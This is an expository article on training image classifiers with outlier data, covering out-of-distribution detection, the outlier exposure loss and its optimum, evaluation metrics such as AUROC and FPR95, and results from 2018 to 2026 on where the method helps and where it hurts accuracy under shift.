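# Limits of training with outlier data for robustness to out-of-distribution inputs

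## Inputs unlike the training data, and what outlier training aims at

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. It usually works well on new inputs from the same source as those examples, but after deployment it also receives other inputs. In training with outlier data, engineers add real or artificial examples unlike the ordinary ones, hoping that the classifier will then cope with unfamiliar inputs, including kinds that nobody thought to add. It is hard to establish whether this hope is justified, partly because "cope" can mean two different things.

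A classifier might be trained to assign the main object in each photograph from a car's front camera to one of five classes: car, lorry, bus, bicycle or pedestrian. If all its training photographs come from one city in clear weather, a car in fog will look different from the cars it was trained on, but "car" is still the right answer. If the main object is a deer, none of the five classes is right, but the classifier will output one of them anyway. *False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation* (2022) describes a network trained on German streets that labelled animals on Indian roads as "person" or "nature".

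An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same source as the ordinary training data, with the same frequencies, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different source. A bright purple bus in the same city on the same sort of day is rare but still in-distribution, because the terms describe where an input comes from, not how odd it looks. The fog is a *covariate shift*, a change in the inputs that leaves the right answer unchanged. If $x$ is the input and $y$ its label, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The deer is a *semantic shift*, in which inputs belong to none of the classes the model was trained to recognize. Such inputs can be *near outliers*, which closely resemble the known classes (a motorcycle, for a classifier trained to recognize bicycles), or *far outliers*, which clearly do not (a page of text).

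These terms are less settled than the definitions suggest. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that there is no generally agreed, precise definition of "out-of-distribution". *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark for detectors, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is a known class. The two shifts can also be hard to tell apart. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a classifier for dogs and vehicles that has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat is then either a new class or an unusual animal, depending on whether the classifier's first category is taken to be dogs or animals.

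*OOD detection* means flagging an input as out-of-distribution so that the system can abstain or ask for help. In the driving example, the car slows and hands over to the driver. *OOD generalisation* means giving the right answer on an out-of-distribution input, such as "car" for a car photographed in fog. Only detection is possible for the deer, since all five available answers are wrong. Fog allows either response, but the two goals conflict, because a detector that flags every foggy photograph meets its specification perfectly while making the car useless in bad weather.

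Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make this objection to much of the earlier work on detection. One of their test cases is a system that learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single source. X-rays from other hospitals and machines look different, but the system should still give reliable answers on them, because the point of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data. However, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues that a detector for covariate shift is necessary when a system is used at night, since accuracy drops even though the objects may be familiar.

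Both positions seem right, depending on how thick the fog is. Refusing throws away a correct answer in thin fog, but it is the best available output when the fog hides the cars. This is the reasoning behind *failure detection*, which tries to flag whatever the classifier gets wrong, regardless of where the input came from. The drawback is that the line between "in" and "out" moves with every new version of the model.

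### Softmax confidence, AUROC and FPR95

Many detectors start from numbers that the classifier already produces. For each class the network computes a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The largest softmax probability is the *softmax confidence*, and its class is the classifier's answer. Suppose the deer produces a logit of 4 for pedestrian, 1 each for bicycle and car, and 0 each for bus and lorry. The softmax confidence is then 88%, and raising the top logit from 4 to 5 increases it to 95%. The exponential turns a modest lead into near-certainty, and because the five probabilities must add up to one, the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these".

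Softmax confidence is a poor guide if read literally. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. But they also found that confidence on real digits tends to be even higher, so ranking inputs by confidence is still useful. This suggests a simple detector that uses one minus the softmax confidence as an outlier score and flags every input scoring at or above a chosen threshold.

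*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a built-in weakness of the score. The score measures uncertainty about which label to give, which is different from uncertainty about where the input came from. It is therefore high for an ordinary photograph of a bus half hidden behind a lorry, and low for an outlier such as a deer that happens to share the features the network uses to recognise pedestrians.

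To see how researchers grade such a detector, take ten invented scores from the road classifier:

| Photographs | Outlier scores |
|---|---|
| Five ordinary street scenes | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.60 |
| Five animals | 0.15, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.75 |

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random in-distribution input. Five animals and five street scenes make 25 pairs. The animal has the higher score in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 88%. The other three pairs all involve the street scene that scored 0.60, which could be the bus behind the lorry. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. The digit classifier does rather well, with an AUROC of 90% despite its 91% confidence on noise.

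A working car needs a threshold for flagging images, but AUROC is calculated without choosing one. *FPR95* (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the error rate on one group when the threshold is set to classify 95% of the other correctly. With only five photographs in a group, 95% has to mean all five. Flagging all the animals requires a threshold of 0.15, which also flags one of the five street scenes, so FPR95 is 20%. If the threshold is instead set to let all the street scenes through, it must be just above 0.60, which misses three of the five animals, so FPR95 is 60%.

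That is the same detector with the same ten scores, and papers use both definitions. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, report the share of ordinary inputs flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports the share of outliers accepted as ordinary when 95% of ordinary inputs are accepted. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, noticed that papers cite one another while switching between the two definitions without saying so. Both are still in use. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the second, while Zhang and colleagues use the first. Two FPR95 figures are comparable only if they use the same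 definition. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the groups and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

Neither measure reflects how rare outliers are. If one photograph in ten thousand contains a deer, a 20% false-alarm rate means about two thousand false alarms for each deer.

### How the two aims collide in practice

Zhang and colleagues measured the fog problem on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They first tested detectors against near outliers, then added shifted pictures of the known classes (corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions, and a newly collected set) to the group that a good detector should accept. AUROC fell by more than 10% for most detectors, and from 76% to 61% for the plain softmax score.

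A harsher test compares *only* shifted pictures of known classes with clean photographs of new classes. In Yang and colleagues' ImageNet-OOD experiments, the softmax score reached an AUROC of 55.5% when the known-class images had corruptions such as noise and blur, and 46.4% when they were sketches. A figure below 50% means that a sketch of a known class usually gets a higher outlier score than a photograph of a new one. The eight more elaborate detectors all did worse than the softmax score on both counts. Three of the newer detectors scored one photograph of an ostrich as more ordinary than 99% of the new-class images. After a simple zoom, which left the classifier's answer unchanged at 98% confidence, that figure dropped to about 61% for two of them. Progress since then has been modest, with seven established detectors averaging between 63% and 72% AUROC under covariate shift in *Tracking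 the Discriminative Axis* (2026).

Those detectors are applied to finished classifiers. Training can widen the conflict, because training for either detection or generalisation tends to push the outlier score in the same direction for every unfamiliar input. *Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows this on road scenes, using networks that label every pixel. Training for detection raised uncertainty on both unknown objects and weather, and training for generalisation lowered it on both. On one set of 200 fog, rain, snow and night scenes with inserted objects, training with colour changes and blur slightly raised the mean overlap between predicted and correct regions for known classes, from 46.9% to 48.6%, but worsened FPR95 from 55.5% to 72.8%. A network trained for detection cut FPR95 to 14.4%, but its overlap fell to 45.6%.

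That last drawback is small, but it can be larger. Li and colleagues used *outlier exposure*, which trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers while it learns its ordinary task, and found that accuracy on covariate-shifted images dropped by over 10%. Even ordinary improvements in training can worsen detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 ImageNet classifiers of identical architecture. Detection improved with accuracy at first, then declined once advanced training recipes raised accuracy above the baseline.

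The two aims tend to conflict, but they don't always. Gao and colleagues also trained a network on generated scenes that contained both kinds of shift at once, using a loss function that encourages high uncertainty only on unknown objects. On the same 200 scenes, it reached an FPR95 of 1.0% and an overlap of 54.1%, better on both aims than any of the single-purpose networks. The network needs a training signal that distinguishes the differences that matter from those that don't, and training it to be uncertain about unusual inputs does not provide that signal.

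### The extra training data, and the test that decides

This work uses four kinds of extra data. Collected outliers are real examples from outside the known classes, such as photographs of deer, dogs and boulders for the road classifier. Artificial outliers serve the same purpose, but engineers generate or compute them. Both kinds can act as *auxiliary outliers*, which stand in during training for the unknown outliers that come later, usually so that the model learns to detect them. Distorted examples that keep their labels are used to improve generalisation. For example, software adds fog to a photograph of a car, and the label remains "car". Very broad data covers so much of the world that fewer inputs are unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues observe that generalisation often improves most when developers train larger models on larger and more diverse data, and build in known invariances.

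For all four, the natural test of success, which uses new examples of the outliers added in training, doesn't show whether the classifier can handle other unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the engineers add ten thousand correctly labeled foggy photographs, and accuracy on new foggy photographs rises from 60% to 90%. The classifier has improved in fog, but new foggy photographs from the same source are now in-distribution with respect to the enlarged training set. The result doesn't show how the classifier will do in snow, in smoke, or behind a cracked lens. Tests of detection have the same problem. If a classifier learned to be unsure about deer and then passes a test on other deer, it has in effect learned a sixth class, and the test doesn't show whether it would be unsure about other unfamiliar objects.

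The informative test is to train on some kinds of shift and measure performance on others that were held out of training altogether. Keeping the two separate takes care. Hendrycks and colleagues removed from their auxiliary outliers every image that also appeared in the related test collections. Zhang and colleagues found that the categories of training and test outliers overlapped in the first version of their own benchmark, which turned detection into "a trivial supervised classification problem". Tuning can also leak information, as it did when the designers of several earlier detectors chose settings by looking at the test outliers.

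Even when training and test categories don't overlap, some test categories can be closer to the training data than others. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "other" class made from pictures of cups and skyscrapers, and tested it on the remaining classes of a 100-class image collection. The classifier put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the "other" class, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. All four classes were absent from training, and an average over them would have hidden this difference. Similarly, motion blur is only slightly new to a model trained on another kind of blur, as bottles are to a model trained on cups. A result on held-out shifts therefore means little unless it is clear how much they differ from the shifts used in training.

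## How a classifier is trained to flag real outliers

Outlier exposure is the standard way to train a classifier on collected outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues, who named the method in 2018, take a trained classifier and train it a little longer on its original labeled training set together with a collection of outliers, which need no labels.

Each training step has four parts:

1. The training program draws a batch of ordinary examples and computes the usual classification loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A bus that gets 90% for "bus" contributes 0.11, and a bus that gets 10% contributes 2.30.
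2. It draws a batch of outliers and computes an outlier loss, which is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. The formula is the same minus-logarithm, averaged over all the classes.
3. It multiplies the outlier loss by a fixed weight, $\lambda$, and adds it to the classification loss.
4. It changes the network's parameters slightly, in the direction that reduces the total.

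If $f_k(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ and there are $K$ classes, the total is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the examples from that source and $y$ is the correct label.

The deer that the road classifier labeled a pedestrian with 88% confidence has an outlier loss of 2.93. With five classes, the lowest possible loss is 1.61, which occurs when each class has a probability of 20%. To reduce the loss, the training program uses its slope with respect to each logit, which is that class's current probability minus 20%. The slope is +68 percentage points for "pedestrian" and negative for the other four classes, so a training step lowers the pedestrian logit and raises the rest. Because the same parameters process every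 image, the step also changes the output for other deer, and perhaps for things nothing like deer.

Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, low enough that accuracy on the ordinary task barely changed. For most of the image classifiers, ten extra passes through the ordinary data were enough. Their outlier collections were so large that training used only a small part of them. Training can pass through a small collection repeatedly, as in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases.

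The classifier keeps the same form and set of outputs, and the detector still compares the softmax confidence with a threshold. A slightly better score measures how close all the probabilities are to equal, instead of using only the largest one. On a 200-class problem, this score cut the false-alarm rate of the classifier trained with outliers from 14.0% to 7.5%.

### The output that minimises the loss

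It is possible to work out what a perfectly trained network would do. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of ordinary inputs at $x$, meaning how often the ordinary source produces inputs very close to $x$, and let $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the same for the training outliers. Let $p(k \mid x)$ be the chance that an ordinary input at $x$ belongs to class $k$. The contribution of the point $x$ to the total loss is then

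$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k\mid x)+\frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}\Big]\log f_k(x)$$

The expression in square brackets is a fixed weight for each class. When the $f_k$ have to add up to one, a sum of this form is smallest if each $f_k$ is proportional to its weight. The weights add up to $p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)$, so the ideal output is

$$f_k^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k\mid x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

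Take ten classes, $\lambda=0.5$, and an input whose class would be beyond doubt if it were ordinary:

| Training outliers near this input | Ideal confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| As dense as ordinary inputs | 0.70 |
| Ten times as dense | 0.25 |
| Outliers only | 0.10 |

This behaviour is desirable, with one flaw. An ordinary input that is equally likely to be a car or a lorry has an ideal confidence of 0.50 when there are no outliers nearby. An unmistakable car also has an ideal confidence of 0.50 if outliers are 2.5 times as dense as ordinary inputs at that point. Even perfect training therefore leaves the weakness that Li and colleagues described in the softmax score, which does not distinguish an unclear label from an unfamiliar source.

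Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the same optimum and put it in a more revealing form. Let $r(x)=p_{\text{in}}(x)/[p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)]$, which is the probability that an input is ordinary if there are $\lambda$ outliers for every ordinary input. Then

$$f_k^*(x)=r(x)\,p(k\mid x)+\frac{1-r(x)}{K}$$

An exposed classifier thus combines an ordinary classifier with a binary discriminator between ordinary inputs and training outliers. If the outliers encountered after deployment came from the same source as the training outliers, $r(x)$ alone would be the best possible score, and mixing in the class probabilities would only make it worse. The mixture is more useful when the new outliers are different, because it relies less on the particular outliers used in training.

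Engineers can also use the same data to train an extra "none of these" class, or a separate output that estimates $r(x)$. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared these alternatives with outlier exposure, using the same network design and training schedule, on five combinations of datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, a plain classifier accepted 61% of the outliers on average, outlier exposure accepted 19.5%, and the alternatives accepted between 18% and 20%. Sharing the network was the only choice that clearly mattered. A discriminator trained on its own did worse than one that shared its internal features with the classifier, which suggests that learning to tell ordinary classes apart also helps a network distinguish them from outliers.

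The formula does not determine the output for every input. The *support* of a distribution is the region of input space in which it can produce examples. Outside the support of both the ordinary data and the training outliers, both densities are zero, so the formula gives 0/0 and the loss does not depend on the network's output. Giving such an input 99% for "pedestrian" results in the same loss as giving it 20% for each class. The network's output there depends on its design, its starting parameters and the features it learned from the training examples.

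Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend training outliers whose support covers the whole input space, so that the ideal is at least defined everywhere. Uniform random noise meets this condition in theory because it can produce any image, but in practice it produces static, which a network can separate from photographs without learning anything about deer. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't reasonable to expect a discriminator trained against noise to provide much information about photographs of other classes. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether exposure to some outliers helps with different ones, because the mathematics doesn't settle it.

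### The experiments of 2018

Hendrycks and colleagues trained five image classifiers. The outliers for three of them came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures scraped from the web, which its creators have since withdrawn because it contained offensive images. The outliers for the other two were photographs from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, after the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes were removed.

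They tested each classifier on eight or nine kinds of outlier, including noise, textures, scenes and objects from other collections, and used none of these to choose $\lambda$. The table gives the average FPR95, which here is the share of ordinary images that the detector wrongly flagged.

| Ordinary task | Before exposure | After exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House-number digits (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% |
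| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes (Tiny ImageNet) | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Scenes, 365 classes (Places365) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

These gains are large, but not all of them show transfer to new kinds of outliers. Images collected broadly from the web presumably include many landscapes and brick walls, so the scenes and textures in the tests were probably not very different from those the network had trained on.

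The house-number classifier is the best early evidence that a classifier can learn from one sort of outlier to flag another. Its training outliers were natural photographs, yet exposure to them cut false alarms from 11.4% to 0.3% on a test with icons and emojis, and from 6.4% to 0.1% on photographed letters, which look far more like digits than a landscape does. But this was a favourable case. The plain classifier was already good at flagging non-digits, and house-number digits look rather alike, so a network can do well by learning what they have in common and being unsure about everything else. That is much harder with a hundred classes running from apples to motorcycles.

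The averages also obscure how much the benefit varied between tests. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, false alarms fell from 47.6% to 0.5% on one type of random noise and from 42.8% to 12.2% on textures, but only from 43.5% to 28.0% on CIFAR-100, whose classes are different but similar in kind. For the CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, they fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. For the scene classifier tested on 69 unfamiliar kinds of scene, they rose slightly, from 87.3% to 87.5%.

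The Tiny ImageNet classifier is an exception. On 800 other ImageNet classes, its false alarm rate fell from 67.3% to 11.6%. The training outliers shared no classes with the test images, but they were also ImageNet photographs, which probably made the test easier.

The method also works on text and on models other than classifiers. With Wikipedia sentences as outliers, it cut the false alarm rate of a newsgroup-post classifier from 42.4% to 4.9%, at a threshold that caught 90% of outliers. PixelCNN++, a model that estimates how probable an image is, was trained on CIFAR-10 but usually rated images of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC for detecting them was 15.8%, far worse than the 50% expected from guessing. After training with outliers, using a loss suited to such models, its AUROC was 75.8%.

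Most of these results come from briefly retraining a finished network with outliers, but using outliers from the start can work better. On CIFAR-10, this gave a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, compared with 9.5% for brief retraining. The error rate on the ordinary task was also lower, at 4.3% compared with 5.2% for the plain classifier. When training with outliers hurts performance, it does so mainly on ordinary classes seen under unfamiliar conditions.

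### How many outliers, and which ones

Training does not need a huge number of outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues often used only about 1% of the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, and a fixed set of 50,000 images worked nearly as well.

The variety of outliers matters more, up to a point. One experiment exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to some of the classes in CIFAR-100 and measured AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes into account how rare outliers are. The tests had one outlier for every five ordinary images. Average AUPR was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty. Further classes added almost nothing. By comparison, the average in the main experiment was 59.2% without exposure and 90.5% with the web pictures.

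In the reverse experiment, a CIFAR-100 classifier exposed to CIFAR-10 hardly improved. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, later tried the same pairing on two network designs and tested on Tiny ImageNet. AUROC rose modestly, from 79.5% to 83.1% for one design and from 81.8% to 83.0% for the other.

A more plausible explanation than CIFAR-10 having only ten classes is that the outliers lack variety relative to the ordinary data, since ten outlier classes helped a good deal in training the CIFAR-10 classifier. A network that has to recognise a hundred classes needs a more complicated boundary around them, and ten outlier classes touch that boundary in only a few places.

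The evidence is mixed on how close the outliers should be to the ordinary data. In favour of closeness, Mukhoti and colleagues got their best results, AUROCs of 84.4% and 85.6% on the same test, from generated images that closely resembled CIFAR-100 but showed no recognisable object. House numbers, the most remote outliers they tried, gave the smallest gains. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that detection in text improved significantly when they processed the outlier sentences to look more like the ordinary ones. If the two sources differ in some trivial way, such as formatting, the network can reduce the outlier loss by detecting that difference, without learning anything useful.

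However, training on outliers close to the known classes can make a classifier worse at flagging more distant ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave the most difficult outliers extra weight, the classifier got better at flagging the hardest test outliers but slightly worse at flagging noise. A boundary that is accurate near the known classes can still be badly placed further out.

In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) tested how few outliers are enough for training. Their task was simpler than the ones above because the network learns a single ordinary class, such as aeroplanes, and flags everything else, without having to tell several known classes apart. They trained standard two-way classifiers to separate the ordinary class from random photographs that contained none of the test classes. On a set of 30 ImageNet classes, the average AUROC was 97.7%, against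 91.6% for the best earlier method. About 256 random outliers were enough to beat that method.

One experiment used a single outlier for training. With a method that pulls ordinary examples towards one point in the network's feature space, the average AUROC over ten ImageNet classes was 79.3% for the best choice of image and 39.2% for the worst. A standard classifier ranged from 26.3% to 75.5%. The upper figures should be read with caution because the search picked each image by its score on the test outliers, and an engineer without those outliers couldn't make the same choice. The experiment does show that performance can depend heavily on which image is used. The worst images often had colours similar to the ordinary class, so the advantage of close outliers may well disappear when there are very few of them.

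Liznerski and colleagues also found variety among outliers less important than expected. A network trained only to separate cars from beavers was a competitive detector of non-cars, even though the test contained no beavers. More outlier classes still improved average performance. This doesn't really contradict the 2018 results, because with one ordinary class, the network can detect many outliers by learning what cars look like. When they made the ordinary data more varied by treating every class but one as ordinary, they needed more outliers to get good results, which fits the explanation above for the failure of CIFAR-10.

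Random photographs were of little use for detecting subtle defects in factory images of screws, bottles and other products. Training with all the ImageNet outliers gave an AUROC of about 70% at best, while a method designed for industrial inspection reached about 99%. Adding more photographs made almost no difference, because unrelated images, such as pictures of cats, don't show how a good screw differs from a scratched one.

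### Replacing the uniform labels

Outlier exposure treats every outlier as equally unlike every class, even though many outliers resemble some classes more than others. A school bus is an outlier for a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, but it looks much more like a truck than a cat. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that forcing the classifier to assign the bus equal probability for each class destroys useful information about how the classes relate to one another.

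Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE) replaces the uniform target with a softened version of the network's prediction. It divides the logits by a temperature, $T$, before applying the softmax function. For the deer with logits of 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, a temperature of 4 turns the 88% for "pedestrian" into a target of 37%, with 18% each for bicycle and car and 14% each for bus and lorry. An infinite $T$ would make the target uniform. AOE adjusts $T$ between 1 and 10 during training, using an extra loss term that favours flatter targets.

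If $T$ is above 1, only the uniform output exactly matches its own softened version, so the outlier loss still pushes outputs toward uniform, but less strongly than before. This makes it easier for the classification loss to keep trucks and school buses near each other. Wan and colleagues support this with a theorem showing that too much flattening lowers an upper limit on the gap in confidence between ordinary inputs and outliers. Lowering that limit doesn't prove that the gap itself shrinks, so the argument rests mostly on the measurements.

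### Results on benchmarks in 2026

Wan and colleagues ran their comparison on OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues in which the training and test outliers come from different classes. The figures below are again FPR95, but here FPR95 is the share of outliers the detector *accepts*, so they can't be compared with the 2018 false-alarm rates. The "no outliers" column gives the best result from seven methods that never train on outliers, including the plain softmax score. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

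| Ordinary data and test outliers | Plain softmax | No outliers | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 48.2% | 26.5% | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 31.7% | 12.8% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 54.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 58.7% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 54.8% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 35.4% | 25.3% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

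After eight years, the original method is still hard to beat on near outliers for the two CIFAR tasks. On far outliers, which should be easier to detect, it does slightly worse on CIFAR-10 than the best method trained without outliers, and clearly worse on ImageNet-200, where it barely improves on the plain softmax score.

This is close to the opposite of the 2018 pattern, in which detection of remote outliers improved most. The choice of training outliers probably explains much of the difference. For the CIFAR tasks, the training outliers come from Tiny ImageNet, as does part of the near test group, although the classes differ. A network could do well on that part by learning what Tiny ImageNet pictures have in common. The far group includes house numbers and handwritten digits, which have little in common with those pictures. Li and colleagues, who used the same training outliers, also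 found no improvement on handwritten digits.

AOE improves on the original in all six rows, but its only large gain is on far outliers for CIFAR-100. On near outliers for the same task, it gains 0.6 points. On ImageNet-200, it still does worse than the best method trained without outliers.

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a second comparison, with a similar result on a larger task. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, outlier exposure cut the share of accepted outliers from 52.2% to 13.8%. With the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it cut the share only from 75.2% to 61.9%, while two recent methods that need no outliers reached about 49%. The ImageNet improvement may not be entirely due to the outliers, because the extra training also raised accuracy on the ordinary task from 68.7% to 75.9%.

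Shen and colleagues think the problem arises because outlier exposure acts only on the network's final output. Their method, RecOE, works on the internal features that produce that output. It fits one small set of directions to the features of ordinary images and another to those of the outliers, and trains the network to keep the two apart. The outlier score then depends on which set reconstructs a new image better. This reduced the share of accepted outliers to 4.4% on CIFAR-10 and 36.3% on ImageNet, so training outliers can still help on a large task if the method uses them better.

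RecOE's advantage was less clear when Shen and colleagues changed the training outliers. They used 100 ImageNet classes as the ordinary data and 800 others as the outliers, instead of the much broader collection used before. RecOE still accepted fewer test outliers than plain outlier exposure (63.6% against 69.2%), but its AUROC was also lower (80.8% against 85.8%).

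## Where exposure to real outliers stops helping

In the 2026 comparisons, outlier exposure helped a great deal with some test outliers and hardly at all with others. Much of this difference comes from what the training outliers happen to share with each other and with the known classes.

### Features that suit only one kind of outlier

A classifier classifies a picture by its *features*, the numbers that the network's last hidden layer computes from it. Training favours features that separate the known classes, and these may be useless for anything else. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', since the task had not required the network to tell the two apart. A detector that measures how far a picture's features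 lie from those of the known classes reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

Training on outliers can lead a network to learn more features, but the useful ones differ from one kind of outlier to another. Li and colleagues showed this with a network trained on ImageNet. They reduced its features to the 32 combinations that varied most across ImageNet and the outlier collection ImageNet-OOD, then measured distance using only those. Detection of ImageNet-OOD pictures improved, but detection of textures and nature photographs got significantly worse. Fitting the features to the test outliers raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average over four networks. The networks therefore contained the information needed to detect those outliers, but finding it required the test outliers themselves, which an engineer doesn't have.

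That experiment is only indirect evidence, because it adjusted already trained classifiers without exposing them to outliers. Li and colleagues provided more direct evidence by exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to varied photographs and testing it on six collections. Detection improved on most of them but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST. White digits on a black background look so unlike photographs that learning to tell CIFAR-10 pictures from other photographs probably didn't help.

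The keyboard and porcupine experiment shows the same thing on a small scale. Li and colleagues used the language model BERT to measure how similar the classes were in meaning. The "other" class, trained on cups and skyscrapers, worked for test classes close to those two, such as bottles, but failed for those closer to the known classes, such as hamsters. A rule such as "furry things are porcupines" would have fitted all four training classes, but it would classify a hamster as a porcupine.

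Crude rules work unusually well when there are only four classes in training, and a more varied set of outliers would eliminate many of these rules. Li and colleagues accept that an "other" class can succeed if its examples share some structure and represent what the system will encounter, but they consider this unrealistic for tasks such as driving, where the unfamiliar object is different each time.

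Pre-training on very broad data also helps, because the network starts with many features that training on its own task would never have produced. A ResNet-50 (a standard image network) trained only on ImageNet accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD pictures when the softmax threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a far larger network pre-trained on 142 million images, accepted 56.2%, or 44.8% with the largest logit as the score. This is a substantial improvement, but even with the largest logit the network still accepts nearly half the outliers.

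A better score could recover only some of the rest. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier directly on the features of ordinary pictures and test outliers, to estimate the best any detector could do with those features. Even with features from the DINOv2 network, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect.

Some of the benefit of pre-training comes from overlap with the test data rather than from transfer. AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-OOD comes from. Those networks had already seen examples of the "unknown" classes.

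### Lower accuracy on shifted images

Exposure to outliers can also make a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of over 10% in a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data. They compared ordinary training with training that included outliers from the start, with 128 ordinary pictures and 256 outliers in each step and an outlier weight of 0.5. They trained each version three times and averaged the results.

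They then tested both versions on known classes under new conditions. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain other photographs of the same kinds of object, while CIFAR-10-C applies 15 distortions to CIFAR-10 pictures, including fog, snow, blur and heavy compression. The exposed network's accuracy fell by over 10% on these sets, and it also fell significantly on ordinary test pictures.

In theory, this shouldn't happen on ordinary pictures, because perfect training would only mix an equal share for every class into the prediction. That lowers the model's confidence but doesn't change which class ranks first.

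A car in thick fog is different because the ordinary source may never produce such a picture. If training outliers occur near it, the ideal output for the five-class road classifier is 20% for each class. If none do, the loss does not constrain the output there.

Real networks have a further problem because the same parameters process every picture. Outliers share features such as wheels, fur and grass with the known classes, so lowering confidence on outliers weakens features that the known classes rely on. Suppose the logit for "car" is 4 higher than the logit for "lorry" on a clear photograph of a car. If fog cuts that lead by 3, the network still classifies the photograph correctly. But if outlier exposure has already reduced the lead to 2.5, the same fog makes the classification wrong.

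In an extreme case, training with outliers can make a classifier uncertain about ordinary data too. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Devesh Shah exposed a classifier of apple-leaf diseases to outliers. A large outlier weight combined with a high learning rate made its predictions collapse towards equal probabilities, even on ordinary leaf images. Using outliers from the start of training was also unstable with about 10,000 pictures, so Shah had to start from a classifier that was already trained.

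Part of the loss that Li and colleagues found may have a simpler cause. The training outliers, STL-10 and most of CINIC-10 all consist of ImageNet pictures, so the network may have learned to assign low confidence to anything that looks like ImageNet. That can't explain errors on distorted CIFAR-10 pictures.

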